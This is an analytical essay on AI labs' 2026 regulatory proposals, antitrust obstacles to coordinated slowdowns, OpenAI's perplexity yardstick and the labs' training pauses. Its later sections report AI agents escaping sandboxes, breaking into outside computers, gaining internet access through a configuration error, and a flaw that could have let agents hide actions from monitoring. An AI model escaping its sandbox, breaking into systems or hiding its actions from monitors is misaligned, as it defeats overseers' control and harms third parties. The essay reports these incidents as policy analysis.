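**Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Anthropic already writes risk reports, so it would have less new work than a lab that doesn't. The disadvantage to rivals may be small, though. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another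 as its real policy.

**Testing and auditing.** The compulsory tests would cover dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could then block a model's release, or its training and use inside the lab. This would be a real constraint on Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks models. That is self-interested in a way, because it would protect Anthropic from arbitrary government decisions, but it would protect smaller companies in the same way.

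Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Their access puts trade secrets at risk, and the companies with the most valuable secrets have the most to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted the idea, so a law would mainly affect the labs that haven't.

Only a significantly more capable model would trigger the 60 to 90 day wait. An agency could lengthen it, and research on safety and security would probably be exempt. A company that doesn't build frontier models would never have to wait.

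Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and its rival finishes a similar one in April. If both must wait 90 days before using their models to build successors, the first can start in April and the second in July, still three months apart. Without the wait, each round of self-improvement could come faster than the last, and the same three months would give the first lab a growing lead in capability. So if recursive self-improvement works as Amodei fears, the leading lab would lose the most from the wait.

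The meaning of "more capable" also matters. If the law compares a new model with the best one anywhere, a lab that is only catching up might not have to wait, but if it compares the model with the same lab's previous one, every lab would have to wait.

Some critics think Anthropic wants the wait because it is no longer ahead. OhmyNews points out that the second essay followed Google's release of Gemini 4, which reviewers rated above Claude in coding and other areas. But in September Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly", and cited the companies' own claim that their lead was widening. Critics can find a selfish motive for the wait whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, so the fact that a wait might benefit Anthropic is weak evidence that its leaders don't mean what they say.

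An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each requires. It could block a model that fell short even if the model posed no imminent danger. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) says these powers together come close to a licence to train, which he considers the most far-reaching idea in the essay. In September Amodei had also suggested a cap on the computing power that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer.

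Thresholds would also favour the lab with the best safeguards, and Anthropic believes it is that lab. "Raising Rivals' Costs", by Salop and Scheffman, describes this kind of advantage. But the rivals that thresholds would hurt, such as xAI and Meta, have the money to improve their safeguards, and the purpose of the rule is to get them to do so.

The five principles leave out some of the labs' cheapest competitors, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Those developers have released new open-weight models nearly every month this year, some of them up to 30 times cheaper to use, according to Freedom Bunker. American customers could still download them. Amodei separately supports three bills on exports to China, which would hold back foreign rivals more directly than the five principles would hold back an American start-up. He says that a larger American lead would give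 the labs room to be careful, but it would also be good for their sales.

### State laws and lawsuits

A company looking for protection would normally ask Congress for preemption and a liability shield. Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A liability shield keeps a company that follows the rules from losing in court when its product does harm.

Amodei rejects a liability shield in his essay. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, in a passage Zvi quotes. In September Sacks had told the labs to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Other labs may want that, but Amodei didn't ask for it in November. Lawsuits are a bigger threat to a company worth more than a trillion dollars than to a start-up with no assets to seize, so a company building a moat would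 have good reason to want the shield.

His record on preemption is less consistent. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. In the November essay he wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

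In October, between those last two statements, Politico obtained the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. One critic quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* calculated that it would replace almost all of the California and New York laws that Anthropic had supported.

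The replacement was mild in places. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could step in. Labs could pay their auditors directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The auditors wouldn't need a government licence. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought this would leave them competing to offer the least bothersome audit.

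Bullock still called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought passing it would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. He objected especially to language that seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill in a post reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said it was a discussion draft for a few congressional offices, that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the text left state liability law alone. He also said Anthropic would revise the preemption language. He explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere.

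When Amodei wrote six weeks later that federal law should be a floor, he was moving away from his own company's draft. But he was giving up little by then, because Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, had just won both houses of Congress. A revised bill without the preemption would be much better evidence than the essay.

A House discussion draft from June counts against Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't fit the moat reading very well, because preempting state laws reduces the regulatory burden on every developer. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill that would require safety plans and audits from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. A start-up below the revenue threshold would escape the federal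 duties and any state ones covered by the freeze, so it would probably gain more from the bill than Anthropic would.

The journalist Kelsey Piper read the draft differently. She thought Anthropic most feared a president who could make it stop "at the drop of a hat". That fear would be understandable after the three-week suspension in June, and it would explain the demand for a judge better than a wish to crush start-ups does.

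Sacks could still combine the two complaints. Audits and reports cost every company about the same, and a high bar for blocking models means the large labs seldom lose a product. This arrangement would be nearly ideal for an incumbent if small companies had to pay for the audits too, so the argument again depends on the revenue test.

### What the companies supported and paid for

The laws that companies backed before 2026 are a fairer test than their essays, since legislators were deciding whether to pass them. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue over serious harm. Anthropic asked for it to be weakened, and after the legislature amended it, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill. Musk, who owned a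 frontier lab, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though they could afford the compliance costs more easily than almost any other company. They may have disliked this particular bill or preferred federal rules, as OpenAI said it did. But they still judged that the bill would hurt them, which suggests that safety law is not a reliable moat for large AI companies.

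Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic later supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes all three as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing much of this, so the laws were only a small burden to it. In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat labs as compliant with California's requirements if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements.

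Anthropic has answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the laws it backed exempt smaller developers. This is a good reply to the concern about start-ups, but a weaker one to the complaint that Anthropic prefers rules it already follows. However, a company that adopted a practice because it thought it important would presumably want others to adopt it too.

AI labs and their leaders have put money into both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. When Leading the Future, a network of political committees that campaigns for lighter rules, launched in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an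 individual, so his donation doesn't represent OpenAI's position, but it is relevant to reading his November essay on keeping people in control of AI.

The reporter Teddy Schleifer found that Meta put $65 million into politics for the midterm elections, then quietly took back $25 million. Zvi, who cites the figures, calls it anti-regulation money. Meta is as much an incumbent as any company in the world, but it has long published open models and has trailed the leading labs all year. Its spending suggests that the interests of large AI companies differ too much for one law to suit them all.

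Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it has spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting policies that favour data centres. The data-centre spending is plainly commercial, but the rest could pay for sincere arguments or selfish ones, and we can't tell which from the total.

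### Why a benefit doesn't prove a motive

Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fifth and raise Anthropic's profits by 5%. A chief executive who cared only about catastrophe would support it, and so would one who cared only about profit. We therefore can't learn which kind of chief executive Amodei is by proving that Anthropic would make money from the rule. We also can't learn whether the rule is a good one that way. Aircraft certification, for example, makes it very hard to start a company that builds airliners, but it also makes passengers safer.

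The political scientist David Karpf, who has criticised Amodei at length, can accept this and still object to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", so the public shouldn't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Legislators therefore have a reason to write the thresholds and choose the inspectors themselves, even if they believe Amodei. Albergotti (2025) was kinder to Amodei in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, written when Sacks first accused Anthropic of capture. After many years of judging corporate claims, he thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

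To learn about motive, we need choices where safety and profit point in different directions. Two examples are Amodei's refusal of a liability shield, which counts in his favour, and the October bill's high bar for blocking a model, which doesn't. His opposition to the full ban on superintelligence proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders is harder to interpret. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* quotes his reasons for rejecting a pause, and someone who shared them would oppose a ban too, even if they owned no shares.

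The compute line is a cleaner test, though an unfinished one. Anthropic could raise the line in its draft from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶, as in California and New York, and explicitly exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion on research. Frontier labs would all still have to comply, because their models take about 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic would lose nothing by these changes except whatever advantage it gets from burdening smaller companies.

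## Testing the coordination reading

Anyone who wants rivals to slow down together has to propose terms, suggest a way to measure whether everyone is keeping to them, open talks, deal with legal obstacles, let outsiders check compliance, and reply when a rival makes an offer. A leader who only wanted to look responsible could skip most of this work, because a speech gets news coverage without it. These steps are therefore better evidence of a leader's intentions than speeches are. Between July and early December, the labs made more progress on talks and checks than on terms.

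### The staff letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes this as a request for a "verifiable brake". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter with official statements, according to SmarterX, which produces an AI podcast.

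The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to use it yet, so signing committed them to very little. The request was still sensible, since no agreement would last long without a way to check compliance. The letter came out six weeks before Coxon's resignation, so it can't have been a response to that scandal, although it did follow the Hugging Face attack. Zhao's signature suggests that Meta's senior staff don't all share Zuckerberg's view that the industry doesn't need to slow down together.

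Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the labs were converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Altman had just said that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. By the end of July, the labs agreed on the problem and had asked for help with verification, but they still needed to talk to each other.

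### Talks about a standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed an industry standards body before Coxon resigned and before Amodei published his September essay, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report. Hassabis's July proposal prompted the discussions. The companies didn't announce them, and when CNN asked, they declined to comment or didn't reply. That counts somewhat against the reputation reading, because a company looking for credit would normally want people to know. OpenAI confirmed the work a few days later, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

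By late September the plan had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李 (2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR founder Beth Barnes, though nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

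SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, work out how labs should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

People usually argue over who will chair an institution or how it will share work with a government office only when they expect it to exist. But none of the reported tasks concerns how fast a lab improves its models, so a lab could follow every rule without slowing down. Hassabis's July essay had included the power to coordinate a slowdown if necessary, but the reported tasks do not. The talks are good evidence that three competitors want common safety standards, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow down.

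They also fit the moat reading fairly well. SAFA would write the standards for which models count as frontier models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The charge is less persuasive because the planners currently expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments, but those developers could face the same standards once their models become capable enough. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older safety group that the three companies founded with Microsoft, raised a different doubt, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, though the companies' timetable allows them until early 2027.

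### An accord that Zuckerberg could sign

On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. The accord has four parts, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this.

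The 308-word text uses "should" throughout and includes no deadlines, named auditors, penalties or limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as voluntary. AI Central says every signatory already operated the controls it promised. It suspects that the companies were writing their own future rules, since the text says the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations".

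We can't tell from the accord who wants to slow down, because Zuckerberg signed it too. He had said publicly that month that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and the accord didn't require him to change his mind. Amodei and Altman had publicly asked for much more, but it would be unfair to blame them for accepting less from a president who opposed them. The accord may still be a useful starting point. Altman later argued that labs had agreed under it to set standards, and that discussing a common measure of AI progress could help them do so.

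### Pachocki's yardstick

Labs can't agree to stay below a limit without a way to measure where each of them is. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take a text it hasn't seen and look up the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

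L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power L. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

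Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its main evaluation set. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of these scores with the abilities that came with them. The perplexity column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
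| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown new abilities |

Small changes in the scores accompany large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which ability would appear at which score. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. He also thinks AI could help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than safety work could keep up.

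He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor their models. One milestone might be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once the labs reached that milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

Lawmakers tend to base thresholds on computing power, but a cap on computing power would miss improvements in training methods. A cap on perplexity would catch any that made the model better at prediction. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made roughly this point, while doubting that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

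### What the score misses

The biggest weakness is that a model can get much better without its score changing. Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". Other improvements that labs make after pretraining don't lower it either.

Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores even though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still released most of the same products.

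Ivanov tried to measure this leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He compared the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones scored higher, by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual progress would continue under a cap, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

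If that applied to the big labs, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because labs with closed models may work differently, and any lab under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover. Halving the speed would still be a large slowdown compared with anything the labs have agreed to so far.

Comparing labs is difficult too. They divide text into different tokens and test on different data, so a score of 0.80 at one company might not mean the same as 0.80 at another. Measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token would fix the first problem, but the labs would still need a shared test set that nobody had trained on. A lab could also cheat. Ivanov notes that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was.

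Pachocki also says the limit itself is hard to choose. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can score zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that floor, smaller improvements would come with larger jumps in ability, so a limit that looked cautious on the graph might be set too late.

These are reasons to combine perplexity with other tests, as Pachocki also suggests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government measure capabilities directly, perhaps with the Epoch index, which would reflect gains from reasoning. It also suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends. That is at least three times as long as the wait Amodei wants Congress to require.

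Pachocki has named a common measure, which is more than any other lab leader has done, but he hasn't set terms. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. He also didn't give a number for the first limit.

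### Who replied

Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors now have a better idea of where it stands. The proposal might hurt it more, because a shared limit stops whoever reaches it first, and OpenAI would expect to be among the first. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree to common limits. The post also made OpenAI's recent models look very good, so the hype reading can explain some of his enthusiasm.

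Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, replied that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to the test set, so the two scores are directly comparable. But if the labs agreed on a limit of, say, 0.75, Microsoft could keep improving for some time after OpenAI had to stop, which gave it less to lose by joining in.

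Anthropic hadn't published a score. Zvi thinks it should, but he gives a respectable reason for waiting. After its flotation, Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December, which restricts what a newly listed company can say. Shareholders can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if a prospectus left out something important, and they might ask why it didn't include a figure Anthropic already had.

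Despite the quiet period, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model. That isn't quite the same as releasing an old number, because a new decision is easier to defend. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities to perplexity, which is reasonable given how much perplexity misses, but Zvi complains that it hasn't named a particular test. If Anthropic has still offered neither a score nor an alternative some weeks after 14 December, it will no longer have a legal excuse.

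The prospectus is more awkward for the coordination reading. In it, according to Zvi, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers favor this kind of disclaimer, and the statement was consistent with an offer to slow down only if others did. But OpenAI and Google could read the prospectus, and they would have learned from it that Anthropic had no plan to slow down yet.

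Anthropic's Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days but has not said how to decide that a model is capable enough to trigger it. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a way to measure models, but not at what point to stop. Either company could have responded to the other by supplying what was missing, but neither had done so publicly by early December.

In September Musk suggested that competing labs test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This was a simpler offer that needed no definition, and a rival could have tried it with a single model. Amodei and Altman have preferred outside evaluators, who would be less likely to pass secrets to a competitor.

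### Whether competition law stands in the way

Amodei says the labs can't simply agree on a slowdown because American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agree to build fewer cars, prices rise, and courts usually condemn the agreement without looking closely at the carmakers' reasons. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a slowdown could look similar, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers who sue can collect three times their losses.

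Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, so antitrust law does cover agreements about the pace of research. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thinks an industry is better off without competition should ask Congress for an exemption, as some AI companies have since more or less done.

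Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A waiver would protect companies from antitrust claims over a particular kind of agreement, but wouldn't require them to reach one. How well it protected them would depend on who granted it. An agency can promise not to bring a case, but a customer might still sue, so companies that wanted full protection would need a law from Congress.

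Most of the officials who enforce antitrust law, or used to, don't think the labs need an exemption from it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." All three remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about safety, which they had been doing for several weeks.

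Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) go further. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* summarizes them as arguing that the request for an exemption is "a ruse".

The two sides are partly talking about different activities. If Anthropic tells Google how its agents escaped from a test, it is sharing safety information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and the same reasoning should cover most warnings about AI. If Anthropic and Google agree not to train a better model until June, they are restricting what customers can buy. Mondaq's article says the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates. Kanter's reassurance about "that kind of work" doesn't clearly settle them either.

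Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for not talking, and the labs haven't really used it as one, since they have been talking since the summer. But it is a real obstacle to an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" made his request sound less necessary than it was, because the law mostly allows conversations. The companies seem to have asked for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, had already reported that senators tried to attach an exemption to military legislation.

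That lobbying fits the coordination reading, because someone who only wanted an excuse would have been happy to leave the obstacle in place. But Ferguson would expect the same lobbying from companies that want to run a cartel. The terms of the exemption could help to distinguish the two motives, since an exemption limited to published delays, with a government official in the room and no discussion of prices, would be of little use to a cartel.

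Without waiting for Congress, a lab can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it, a procedure known as a business review. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for coordination than the debate over a waiver suggests. Anthropic could, for example, ask about extending its 14-day wait to OpenAI and Google. If the department said it would challenge the plan, critics would have little basis for calling the law an excuse. Approval would remove one of the companies' reasons for not agreeing.

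### A government that doesn't want a slowdown

The labs' other domestic condition is government help. In a passage from his September essay quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace the industry was to regulate every American frontier company, because that "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Zuckerberg's unwillingness to cooperate gives Amodei reason to think so.

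He does face opposition. Trump told the United Nations that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", Fladgate reports. The White House had earlier drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator but, by 李's account, let it stall after Zuckerberg and Huang objected. It then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. A few days before that account appeared, the FTC chairman said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. A lab that took both messages seriously would try to reach an agreement with its competitors but would worry about whether this was allowed.

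Given the administration's hostility, building SAFA without the government was reasonable. The three companies could have blamed Trump and done nothing, so it is also some evidence that they weren't just using the government as an excuse. But the administration's hostility can't explain why OpenAI didn't put a number on its first limit, or why Anthropic didn't name the test it would prefer.

### China

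China is harder to deal with because neither the labs nor Congress can bind Chinese developers. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and China keeps its present pace. If the American labs work at half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. A single 90-day halt would cut the lead from six months to three.

Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two before models become dangerously capable, and he wants the United States to stay ahead meanwhile. On these invented numbers, American restraint alone can't achieve both. Either China has to slow down too, or the American lead has to grow first, which is one reason he supports tighter controls on exports to China. His position is at least consistent. But the same numbers leave plenty of room for smaller steps, and fear of China shouldn't stop three American companies from agreeing to wait a few weeks.

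An early American pause might also make a deal with China more likely. When American companies race ahead while asking China to hold back, Chinese officials can easily conclude that the aim is to keep China behind, as the Global Times did in September. They would have more reason to believe the United States if it had already given up several months of progress.

Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause apply here too. If he is right that an agreement with an authoritarian government would be very hard to enforce, China could welcome the pause, promise to follow, and use the time to catch up. If Patell and Guest are right, a pause of a few months would also do little to convince Chinese leaders who expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage.

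Still, under his own plan, companies in democracies would agree on limits before their governments approach authoritarian ones. That order would give China some evidence of restraint before anyone asked it for a promise. The companies haven't agreed on any limits, so the evidence so far would be mainly Anthropic's short delays and whatever OpenAI has held back.

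## What slowing down has cost the companies so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held back some AI work in 2026, citing safety or security. A delay is better evidence than a speech that a company is willing to slow down, but only if the delay hurt the company and was voluntary. A lab that stops training because its agents have just broken into someone else's computers hasn't shown that it would slow down without such an incident.

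### The delays one by one

| Company and act | Dates (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Did an incident force it? | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos held back | February to June | General release | Use by about 50 partners from April | No | The partners, from April; nobody for the February plan |
| OpenAI: emergency shutdown | From 20 July | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Jobs that met new security rules | Yes, the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research reviewed parts of the system |
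| Anthropic: training environments | Summer, for several weeks | Higher-risk environments and some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Yes, break-ins during tests | Victims could confirm the break-ins, not the pause |
| OpenAI: August pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Partly | Nobody named |
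| Meta: Muse delay | Disclosed in September | Launch of a Muse model | Unstated | Unstated | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: September pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Sales and a product launch | Yes, a model got online | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Reported 28 September | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No, but it did badly in internal tests | Nobody named |
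| Anthropic: later pretraining | November to January, at least | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and product releases | No, according to Amodei | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic: staff transfers | Autumn, still under way | Some work on training and running models | Capabilities work by other staff | No | The staff themselves |
| Anthropic: hold on releases | Announced 30 November | General release of some new frontier models | Sales of existing models | None named | Customers can see that nothing launched, not whether a model was ready |
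| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Safety, security and alignment research | No | Embedded evaluators |

The table leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, because the US government imposed it.

### Pauses after a break-in

OpenAI's interruptions began with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service that ran agents' code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one and restarted those that met stricter security rules.

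OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones, and it later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. In September, it pointed out that its research as a whole had continued.

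That month a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

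OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A rival that had paused alongside OpenAI and relied on its public statements would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. This is a small example of why labs want somebody to check on their competitors.

Outside checking was still patchy. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

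The two pauses in training add up to 25 days. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The pause probably cost something, since idle researchers and late models are expensive. But even a company that cared only about money would stop to fix a leak like this, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and angry customers. The August pause is slightly better evidence of caution, because OpenAI had also seen early signs that its unreleased Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it tightened its rules before Astra had caused any known accident.

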